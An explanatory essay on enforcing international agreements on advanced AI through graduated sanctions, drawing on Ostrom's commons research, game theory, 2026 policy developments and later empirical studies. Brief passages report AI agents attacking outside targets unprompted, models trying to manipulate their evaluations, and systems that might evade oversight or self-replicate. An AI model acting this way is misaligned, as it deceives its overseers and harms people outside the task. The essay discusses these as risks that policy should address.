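# Graduated sanctions for enforcing international agreements on advanced AI development

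## What an agreement on advanced AI would have to enforce

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and increase as offenses become more serious or are repeated. For example, a farmer who takes irrigation water out of turn pays a token fine the first time and a larger one the second, and may lose the use of the canal if he keeps doing it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found this pattern in many communities that had kept a fishery, forest or irrigation system going for generations. The opposite is a one-strike rule, under which the first detected offense brings the full penalty.

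Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss agreements that would restrain the development of the most capable AI systems. If states ever sign one, some party will eventually break it, and the others will have to decide whether their first response should be mild or severe. A mild response allows for honest mistakes and keeps the violator inside the agreement, but it may also give a determined cheat time to finish the prohibited work. The best-known reason for starting mildly is Ostrom's finding, which comes from places where people meet every day and even the worst offender can steal only a limited amount of water.

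Breaches of an AI agreement could differ widely. A government might file its chip count three weeks late. A laboratory might exceed a limit on computing operations because two engineers counted them differently. A government might also secretly build a data center inside a mountain.

### What the parties could limit

Large training runs are the most familiar target. A developer makes an advanced AI model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The parties could cap the size of such a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. This cap would be a compute threshold, an amount of compute (computing power) above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity.

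The sum behind a threshold is short:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Analysts often count stocks of hardware in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If the chip achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 10,000 for about 290 days.

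The same calculation shows why an agreement might also limit stocks of chips. A country with 29,000 idle H100s is 100 days from completing that run, whatever it has promised. If the agreement lets it own only 10,000, or requires it to keep the rest in data centers that others can inspect, it needs longer and the others have more time to notice.

The parties could also restrict certain kinds of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, combines limits on the scale of training with limits on dangerous research. Much of the discussion in 2026 concerns the use of AI systems to do AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests identifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Past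 a threshold, incentives would move chips and staff toward safety work or applications of existing models. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified development steps. The signs she proposes include a rapid rise in the research that AI performs on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in chip use.

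An agreement could also regulate the release of models. It could require tests before the public gets access to a model, or forbid developers to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such rules would not cover a model that its developer uses only in-house. Penalties also could not reverse the publication of weights, because anyone who has them can copy them.

Proposals usually focus on compute because it is the most physical part of AI development. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster of them needs buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, whereas an idea for a better training method can be sent by email. The 2025 draft therefore relies on FLOP thresholds and checks compliance by tracking AI chips. But compute is an imperfect proxy for what people fear. As training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a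 more capable model, so a threshold that nobody revises allows more capable models every year.

### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means that a party keeps its promises under the agreement. Verification is how the parties check this, using tools such as inspections, chip records or satellite images. Even excellent verification only detects violations, so the parties also need enforcement, which is what they do to deter violations or to stop, correct or punish those they find.

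A sanction is one tool of enforcement, a penalty that the other parties to an agreement impose on a party for breaking its rules. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but these export controls are not sanctions in this sense because there is no AI agreement for China to have broken. The parties to a future agreement could, however, make the supply of chips depend on compliance.

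Two terms from economics describe what an agreement protects. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Fish in a lake are the standard example, and Ostrom's cases were of this type. A public good is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. Safety from an AI catastrophe would be a public good, because a country that did nothing to achieve it would benefit as much as one that made sacrifices. Chips are neither, because a seller can refuse to sell a chip and two laboratories cannot both make full use of it at once.

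Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to make a gain that others can no longer undo. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually refers to the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. Suppose the 100-day run described above would give its owner a lasting advantage. If inspectors take 60 days to notice the run and governments take another 60 to agree on a warning, the warning comes 20 days after the run ends.

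### Why a country might cheat

Suppose two countries, A and B, have each promised to hold back. Each can keep the promise ("restrain") or secretly break it ("race"). In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
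| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B cheats, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing gives A one more point in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman describes the same problem between the United States and China. Washington fears losing its advantage in the most consequential technology of the century if American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, and Beijing fears the reverse.

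A sanction reduces the expected gain from racing. Let p be the probability that the others detect cheating and S the size of the penalty they then impose. Racing is no longer worthwhile once p × S is greater than the one point it gains. If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty has to be more than 2 points, and if it is one in ten, more than 10. A first penalty of half a point would deter nobody by itself, even if detection were certain. It would have to work in some other way, such as by credibly signalling that heavier penalties will follow.

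The table may misstate what the countries want. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. In a prisoner's dilemma such confidence does not help, because A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. Her claim fits a different game, in which each country fears the technology enough that racing alone is worth, say, 2 instead of 4. A then does better by holding back if B does, and with these numbers it holds back whenever it thinks B more likely than not to do so. Wagman has a reason to think the governments are in something like this position, since neither gains from losing control of systems that can replicate themselves or evade oversight. But she also wants cheating to leave a country worse off, so she does not rely on shared fear alone.

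Good verification might be nearly enough to secure compliance in this second game, while in the first, much of the incentive to comply has to come from penalties. Nobody outside the two governments knows which set of payoffs their leaders have in mind, and the two sides may see them differently.

Both versions describe a single round. Countries that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose from cheating. In the first game, a country that cheats gains one point once, then gives up two points in every later round if mutual restraint collapses. That loss deters cheating only if there are later rounds, and a violator with a short breakout time may expect to win before they happen.

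### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits how large a training run may be, how many AI chips a country may hold or which models a developer may release. Pressure for one has come partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP examined the letter and found its central term vague and its request general enough to cover many different policies. The request also leaves open what anyone would do to a government that ignored an agreed pace. IFP's own 23 recommendations include research on verification, tighter chip controls and joint US–China guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, but no penalty for a state that breaks a limit.

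Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the sentence that introduces this last step, Amodei names "the challenges of verifying compliance" as the difficulty and does not mention a response to a breach.

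Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favorably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that relies on self-policing. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies volunteered for internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so a company that falls short of it faces no legal penalty under it.

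In November, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The essay does address one kind of penalty, liability. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harms they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. This kind of liability applies to companies after the damage, and gives one government no leverage over another that has broken a promise.

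Mowshowitz noted in early December that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, and IFP counts Altman among the industry leaders who have publicly suggested that they would support managing that pace. Their support doesn't settle who would act against a laboratory that exceeded an agreed limit, and rival companies are awkward candidates. Companies may struggle even to agree on limits without the state, since Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination among them are legally difficult and would require government support.

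The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials from the two countries held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington on September 23–25. The official Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes a regular AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures. The list sets no limit on AI development, so it contains no limit that a penalty could enforce. The duty to report incidents is also undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear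 which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding covers how AI is used, so a country could fully comply while training models of any size. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work, so it is unclear how either would detect a breach or respond to one. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers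 abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

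## Graduated sanctions in villages, fisheries and irrigation systems

The case for mild first penalties goes back to *Governing the Commons*, in which Ostrom (1990) asked how people who share a pasture, a fishery or a canal sometimes avoid ruining it. Ostrom collected cases in which the users had written their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders themselves. The irrigators of Valencia in Spain had done so for at least 550 years. Many policy analysts believed, by contrast, that a shared resource could survive only if a government regulated it or divided it into private property.

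Ostrom limited the study to small common-pool resources, each inside a single country, with between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it for their income. The resources were scarce but renewable, and the users could badly hurt one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. She chose the long-lived cases because they had lasted, so they are not a random sample. She looked for what they had in common and drew up a list of "design principles" that she called "still quite speculative". She did not claim that the users had found the best possible arrangements, or that a group needs every principle on the list to succeed.

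She uses "design principle" to mean a condition that helps explain why these institutions lasted and why each new generation kept the rules. The eighth principle applies only to larger systems.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. Rules about taking from the resource suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labor, materials or money.
3. Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them.
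4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Violators are likely to face graduated sanctions from other users or from officials who answer to the users.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Small groups handle local tasks and belong to larger organizations that handle wider ones.

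In her principle on monitoring, Ostrom writes that monitors "actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior". A CPR is a common-pool resource, such as a pasture, and an appropriator is anyone who takes from it, so monitors check both the resource and its users. Under her principle on sanctions, users who break the rules "are likely to be assessed graduated sanctions", whose size depends on "the seriousness and context of the offense". The word "likely" shows that she is describing what she found, not making a recommendation. The principle doesn't mention repeat offenders, unless "context" covers them, but she discusses them later when she explains why the system works. An outside authority that fined people on a rising scale would satisfy the principle only if it answered to the users.

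Monitoring and graduated sanctions together did not guarantee success. When Ostrom compared her long-lived cases with weaker ones, she rated the fisheries of Alanya in Turkey and Port Lameron in Canada as fragile, although both had monitoring and graduated sanctions. Alanya had no limit on who could join the fishery, and the Canadian government did not recognize Port Lameron's local rules. Her summary table also lists graduated sanctions for a failed fishery, Mawelle in Sri Lanka, although her text mentions only monitoring and suitable rules there. Other researchers have since tested the principles on many more cases, but Ostrom's own comparison gives little reason to think that graduated sanctions work on their own.

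### Fines in Spain, Japan and Switzerland

The best numbers come from Castellón, one of the irrigated plains, or *huertas*, of eastern Spain. Its surviving books of fines list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, more than one a day. The historian Thomas Glick studied these books, and Ostrom built on his figures. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the cases involved farmers trying to get water they had no right to, and the others involved harm such as flooding a road or wasting water.

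Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water when they had the chance. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and each got a turn at the water roughly every two weeks:

1,000 irrigators × 25 opportunities a year = 25,000 opportunities

200 recorded thefts ÷ 25,000 opportunities = 0.008, or just under 1%

The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers stole water at only about 3% of their opportunities. This rough estimate treats every household as an irrigator with one chance to steal per rotation. Still, theft was rare considering that stolen water might save an entire crop in a dry season and the usual fine was a few pennies at most.

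The rules allowed much larger fines. The canal's chief official received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser received the rest, so both had a financial reason to push fines up, but evidently they did not. Fines varied with the seriousness of the offense, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Two-thirds of the people in the book for a given year appear only once. Of the others, 41% appear twice and about one in eight appear more than five times. Ostrom does not report whether repeat offenders paid larger fines, so Castellón is good evidence for light penalties that varied with the seriousness of the offense, but not for penalties that rose with repetition.

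Ostrom's account of Japanese villages relies on the political scientist Margaret McKean, who studied the common forests and meadows of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The villages opened this land only during announced periods, so trespassers were easy to recognize. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught an occasional offender could settle the matter on the spot by demanding cash and sake for himself. The village took back whatever the offender had cut and held his tools and horses until he paid a fine. Written codes set penalties that increased with the offender's record, and fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offense was and how readily he made amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment, which villages used occasionally.

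Detectives could also use their judgment. One of them, by then a respected elder of Hirano, told McKean that he had once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, in the closed commons. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the village headman had set the opening day too late and they might lose their crops. They had to make a donation to the village school.

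The Swiss village of Törbel is a weaker example of graduated sanctions, though Ostrom's table lists it among the cases that have them. A rule of 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money. Cheating is difficult because all the cows go up to the same herdsmen, and someone has to count them on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese in the autumn. But Ostrom calls the fines "substantial" and describes no lighter step before them. Törbel therefore supports her point about monitoring that takes little effort much better than it supports mild first penalties.

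### Why a small fine might be enough

A fine of a few pennies would not deter a thief who weighed it only against the value of the water. To explain the high compliance, Ostrom uses the concept of quasi-voluntary compliance, which the political scientist Margaret Levi developed to describe taxpayers. Paying taxes is voluntary in the sense that most people pay without being directly forced to, but only quasi-voluntary because the state can coerce those it catches not paying. In Levi's account, people pay as long as they believe that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers pay too, because nobody wants to be the only one who does.

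In Ostrom's account, the users themselves take the role that the government has in Levi's. Each farmer in effect promises to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others make the same promise and keep it. Farmers therefore need enforcement mainly to reassure them that the others are keeping theirs.

Suppose a farmer opens his gate during a neighbor's turn and a guard catches him. The guard closes the gate. The farmer pays a small fine and loses some of his good name, since the guard will tell everyone. He also learns that people who steal water get caught, which reassures him that his neighbors are probably not stealing from him. The neighbors, who hear the story, can draw the same conclusion and go on complying. If he keeps stealing, others may start to copy him, so Ostrom expects the penalties to rise, eventually as far as banishment.

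Ostrom gives two reasons for keeping the first penalty low. A heavy fine on someone who normally obeys but broke the rule once under severe pressure may leave him resentful and less willing to obey in future. The person imposing the fine may also be in the same trouble next year and would then want some understanding. Both reasons assume that the punishers can distinguish someone who acted in desperation from a habitual offender. Ostrom expects graduated punishment to work better than a major first fine where the punishers know a great deal about the offender's circumstances.

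A farmer who steals water several times without being caught will suspect that others are stealing too, and will steal more. As the water runs short, his neighbors also become less careful about the rules. In her final chapter Ostrom writes that monitoring and graduated sanctions are "necessary" to prevent this, though she earlier declined to call any of the principles necessary. Her argument here shows only that someone must notice offenses and respond to them. A moderate fixed fine would also reassure the neighbors. The case for graduated penalties depends on the claims about resentment, honest error and habitual offenders. She supports these with plausible reasoning and a few stories, but does not compare villages with and without rising penalties.

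During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one of the Japanese villages McKean studied stole from the commons. They sneaked in at night, cut trees above the permitted size and used forbidden tools. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they expected the hard times to pass. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. Ostrom uses this story to argue against the theory that any lapse in compliance must end in collapse. It does count against that theory, but it is hardly evidence for graduated sanctions, because the villagers had stopped imposing sanctions altogether.

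In a note, Ostrom gives Glick's alternative explanation for the low fines in Castellón. Glick thought they were set low enough that a farmer who really needed more water could take it and pay the fine. On this view the fine worked partly as a price and gave some flexibility to a rigid system of turns. The difference matters because people feel little shame about paying a fine they regard as a price, and their neighbors learn little from it about whether the rule still holds. The fine books fit both explanations, and both could be partly true.

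Glick added that farmers who cheated seriously or defied the guard went before the king's court. Ostrom is right that no outside authority took part in day-to-day enforcement, but the men who imposed fines of a few pennies in Castellón had the backing of a royal court, and it is hard to know how well the fines would have worked without it.

### Why anyone bothers to watch

Whoever watches for rule-breaking and punishes it makes an enemy, while everybody enjoys the benefit. Each user would therefore prefer to leave the job to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Ostrom's answer is that in these places watching takes little effort and brings the watcher something in return.

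In Valencia the farmers along a canal take water one after another. The farmer whose turn is ending would like it to last longer, and the next one would like to start early. Both are already at the canal, so each can keep the other from cheating without taking any extra time. In a federation of nine irrigation societies in the Philippines, the division of work also lets members monitor each other. When the river washes out the dam, each team rebuilds its own section in full view of the others. In 1980 members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid labor and missed just over two.

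Guards have reasons to do their job well. The Japanese detectives kept the sake, and in some villages their post was among the most prestigious a young man could hold. Users can also dismiss a guard who is lazy or unfair. In Valencia, a farmer can take a complaint about a guard or the head of his canal to a water court that has met for centuries on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The court uses no lawyers, and other farmers come to watch.

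Someone who monitors others also learns whether they are complying, which he needs to know if he has promised to comply only if most others do. Even when he catches nobody, he learns that he can safely keep complying. Ostrom regarded this information as a private benefit that earlier theorists had overlooked, because they assumed in their models that everyone had complete information about everyone else's past behavior without having to gather it.

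### What counts as graduated

Of seriousness and repetition, formal models usually keep only repetition. *From Firms to Computation*, for instance, a 2025 paper on institutions and AI governance, gives each player in a prisoner's dilemma a counter that records past defections, and a player with a higher count gets a longer sentence for defecting again. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the theory, puts the same idea in a formula:

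S(t) = f(number of past offenses before time t)

Here S(t) is the sanction at time t, and f is any function that rises with the count. By this formula, flooding a road and emptying the canal each add one to the count and bring the same penalty. The officials of Castellón did not treat such offenses alike, and the Japanese codes took account of both seriousness and repetition. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

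| Rule | First minor offense | Third minor offense | First grave offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated by repetition only | small penalty | larger penalty | small penalty |
| Graduated by seriousness only | small penalty | small penalty | large penalty |
| Graduated by both | small penalty | larger penalty | large penalty |
| One-strike rule | full penalty | full penalty | full penalty |

A one-strike rule can be harsh without ending the relationship, since an offender who has paid a ruinous fine may still belong to the group. The "grim trigger" strategy in game theory goes further. Everyone cooperates until someone defects, and then everyone else defects forever. In a village, one illegally grazed cow would lead all the other families to overgraze the pasture for good. Ostrom points out that they would be punishing themselves along with the offender, and she never saw or read of a real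 community that behaved this way.

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* notes that a single false alarm would also end cooperation permanently under a grim trigger, whereas graduated sanctions leave room to correct the error. If everyone obeys the rules but monitors have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an offense each round, the chance that cooperation lasts 100 rounds under a grim trigger is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under graduated sanctions, each false report would cost an innocent party one small fine.

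Errors can accumulate under graduated sanctions too. If the false alarms all concern the same party, it will have about five offenses on its record after 500 rounds and will face a heavy penalty although it has done nothing wrong. *From Firms to Computation* therefore allows the count of offenses to fall over time. If each offense lapses after 50 rounds, the innocent party will have an average of half an offense on its record. However, a cheat can then wait for its record to clear before cheating again.

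Tit-for-tat is milder than a grim trigger. A player who uses it starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The response is proportionate and stops as soon as the other player cooperates again, but it does not get harsher if the defections continue. If two players both use it and one defects by accident, they will take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. It also works better between two players than in a large group. A herder who answers one neighbor's overgrazing by overgrazing himself hurts every family on the mountain, while a fine falls only on the offender.

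Informal disapproval, such as gossip or a cold greeting, needs no rulebook or official. It accompanied the fines in all these places and probably hurt many offenders more than the money did. But Ostrom doubted that it was sufficient, because if reputation and shared norms had been enough, the users would not have needed to spend time and money on guards and fines.

The definition is harder to apply when a first offense ruins the resource. A farmer with a clean record might break open a dam and empty the reservoir for the year. A rule that counts only repetition would give him a token fine, even though the water is gone, while a rule that also considers seriousness would let the village banish him immediately. Banishment would still count as a graduated sanction, because a smaller offense would have brought a smaller penalty. But a definition that broad would cover almost every criminal code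 in the world. The more distinctive part of Ostrom's finding concerns small, tempting offenses by people who usually obey, and it gives no reason to be lenient with the farmer.

Even banishing an offender would not bring the water back. Ostrom accepted that in some situations a single offense can do so much damage, and the temptation can be so strong, that complete compliance is necessary. Her example is the Japanese village of Shiwa during a severe drought, when the guards were as tempted as everyone else to break the dikes for water. Instead of relying on fines, every adult man patrolled the dikes each night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

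## The evidence that graduation itself sustains cooperation

Ostrom's long-lived communities usually had monitors, penalties and a habit of starting with small penalties, so her cases cannot show which of these kept people cooperating. Any reliable penalty might have been enough, the low starting point might have helped, or it might have mattered most that the monitors were neighbors. The answer affects what another group should copy. If any reliable penalty works, a group might as well begin with a heavy one. If cooperation depends mainly on local monitoring, a rising scale of fines run by distant officials may achieve little.

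To test graduation itself, a researcher would compare groups that use escalating penalties with groups that use fixed penalties that are just as certain. This is hard to do outside a laboratory. Comparing communities with and without graduated sanctions is easier, but those without them may have heavy fixed fines, fines that nobody collects or no fines at all.

### Successes and failures in 77 cases

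Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that evaluated her principles directly or indirectly. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies, each about one or more communities that manage a forest, a fishery or a similar resource. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed the resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and which of Ostrom's principles it met. They coded separately whether monitors were present and whether those monitors were accountable to the resource's users.

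| Condition | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it | Failed with it | Failed without it | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 36 |
| Monitors present | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 63 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 38 |

A case counts in favor of a condition if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. By this measure, 25 cases (13 + 12) count in favor of graduated sanctions and 11 (4 + 7) count against, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is 3.8 for the presence of monitors and 11.7 for accountable monitors, meaning those who are users or answer to users. Of the communities with graduated sanctions, 65% succeeded, compared with 25% of those without. Of the communities with accountable monitors, 27 out of 28 succeeded, compared with 2 out of 10 of those without.

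If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, an association this strong would occur only about 2% of the time. The connection is therefore probably real, but these counts don't show whether it comes from the graduation or from having enforceable penalties at all.

The first row is missing 41 of the 77 cases because Cox and colleagues left an entry blank when a case study did not mention a principle, described it too vaguely, or had an unclear outcome. This was more honest than guessing, but the blanks are unlikely to be random, because a researcher is more likely to describe a scale of fines if it seemed to matter. If the missing cases were split evenly for and against graduated sanctions, the ratio would fall from 2.3 to below 1.5.

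Cox and colleagues also had to analyze each principle separately, because the blanks left few cases with entries for all of them. So they could not check whether the 13 successful communities with graduated sanctions also had accountable monitors, which might explain their success. Because of the blanks, the rows of the table also describe different sets of communities, so the gap between 2.3 and 11.7 is only a rough guide to the relative importance of sanctions and monitors.

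The evidence also has a selection problem, because the cases come from researchers who chose to study community management, and 60 of the 91 studies were explicit evaluations of Ostrom's principles. A researcher who already knows that a forest is in ruins may judge its rules weak for that reason. Coding decisions matter too. In an earlier working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), the same three researchers used a different sample of 112 studies and a different coding method. They counted 40 cases in favor of graduated sanctions and 8 against, a ratio of 5, which is more than twice the ratio they published a year later.

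One of the studies they describe comes closer to separating the effect of graduated sanctions from the effect of enforcement. Ghate and Nagendra compared three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra, all of which had graduated sanctions on paper. Only one strictly applied its penalties, and only that one managed its forest successfully. A rising scale of fines evidently did little for the other two. The comparison cannot show whether a fixed fine, applied as strictly, would have worked equally well in the successful community.

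Penalties may not be necessary everywhere. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, Cleaver found that people would rather spend time negotiating a consensus about water than set up and impose sanctions. The village that seemed best at managing its water also stood out for its farming and its cheerful social occasions. But Cox and colleagues found only a small group of writers who make this argument, and a village with such good relations may have had fewer offenses to deal with.

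### Guards and the direction of cause

Statistical studies of guards show how easily cause and effect can be confused. In the Kumaon Himalaya in India, Agrawal and Yadama found that forests were in better condition where villages hired a guard for more months of the year. In a sample of 48 irrigation systems, Bardhan likewise found more cooperation in those with a guard. But when Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards and imposing fines more often when a forest is already in poor condition.

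Comparing communities could give a misleading picture of how well graduated sanctions work. The fines will look less useful than they are if communities write elaborate scales of fines only after people start stealing, and more useful than they are if only well-organized communities manage to write such scales. Cox and colleagues' counts could contain both errors.

A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests that it may matter whom guards answer to. In Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid and supervised two guards. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to cut too much by the end of the study. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had traditionally been allowed to collect. This unreasonable rule may explain the overcutting just as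 well as the guards' lack of accountability to users does.

### Centuries of written rules

If graduated sanctions were essential, long-lived commons should have used them widely. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) tests this using the written rules of ten Dutch, seven Spanish and seven English commons. Some of the records span more than 600 years. The researchers looked for commons that had lasted at least 180 years, although they report an average of only 154 years for the English ones.

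| Average share | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

A differentiated sanction, in their terms, depends on the circumstances of the offense or the status of the offender. For example, the fine for the same offense might be larger at night than during the day, or larger for an official than for an ordinary member. It is unclear whether the last two rows give shares of all rules or of sanctions only. If they are shares of all rules, about one in six Dutch sanctions was graduated, rather than 7%.

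When the Dutch did graduate their penalties, they could be systematic. In 1621 the commoners of Exel decided to count everyone's sheep once a year. Anyone with too many paid six stuivers for each extra sheep the first time and double that the second time, and the assembly would set the fine for a third offense. In Coevorden, an owner who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, then another if he had not branded them within eight days, and after that he lost the animals.

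De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions were much less important than Ostrom suggested. Their evidence shows that a common can last for centuries with hardly any graduated sanctions in its rules. But they separate graduated from differentiated sanctions more strictly than Ostrom did. Under her principle, sanctions can also depend on the context of an offense, so many of the Spanish sanctions they counted as differentiated might qualify as graduated.

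Rulebooks also leave out what officials did in practice, such as the leniency they showed in Castellón. De Moor and colleagues point out that the archives contain no record of informal penalties. They did not compare lasting commons with failed ones, so they could not test whether graduated sanctions improved a community's chances of lasting.

Their abstract adds that commoners used graduated sanctions mainly against immediate threats to the resource, but the support for this is weak. In Coevorden, which had the most graduated sanctions, only 25 of the 99 dealt with unbranded horses, dead animals that owners had not properly buried, or neglected fences and ditches, all serious matters for a farming town.

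Dutch and Spanish users largely governed their own commons, while in England the manor court set the rules. English commons had the most penalties, and by the end of their recorded history almost every new rule carried one. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who help write the rules understand the reasons for them and need less punishment. That seems plausible, but with three countries and at most ten commons in each, other differences in law, land or recordkeeping could also explain the pattern.

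### Experiments with talk and punishment

In a laboratory, researchers can assign rules to groups at random, so a troubled group is no more likely than others to receive strict rules. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014) describes an early experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner in 1992, in which players in a common-pool resource game could communicate to decide whether to use sanctions. Researchers have continued to study communication and sanctions together because players who can discuss a penalty may use it very differently from players who cannot.

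*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether graduation itself sustains cooperation, using 288 American undergraduates in 72 groups of four. Each group shared 169 on-screen tokens worth two cents each. New tokens grew next to existing ones, so players who held back at first could harvest more later. With the best strategy, a group could collect about 548 tokens in a four-minute round, while groups that grabbed everything at once got about 232.

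In some rounds, a player could give up one token to take two from another player. In the first three rounds, two sets of groups that could neither talk nor punish collected medians of 204 and 215 tokens per round after subtracting penalties. Two other sets that could punish but not talk collected 212 and 209, so punishment without communication gained them almost nothing. Groups whose members could both punish and type messages to each other collected far more, at 346 tokens, or 374 if the experimenters also gave them guidance.

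Every group that could talk could also punish, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of talking. Still, 9 of the 11 groups that began with both options and no guidance decided not to use penalties. Most of their improvement must have come from their voluntary agreements, perhaps helped by knowing that punishment was possible.

The guidance asked players to discuss whether, how and why to use penalties, and to let both the punisher and the punished explain themselves. While groups could talk, those with guidance collected a median of 398 tokens and those without it 348. Groups that had first punished each other in silence and then received guidance did best, collecting about 421. Groups that also started in silence but received no guidance collected 352, and nearly half of them ended with no agreed policy on penalties.

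Across the experiment, 24 of the 72 groups agreed on some system of punishment, and they collected a median of 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the other groups. The nine that agreed to punish offenders jointly did best in the last round in which they could talk. One player wrote in the chat that joint punishment would hurt an offender more and that "you cant retaliate against 3 people as easily". But the groups chose their own systems, so the better-organized ones may have been both more cooperative and more likely to agree on punishment.

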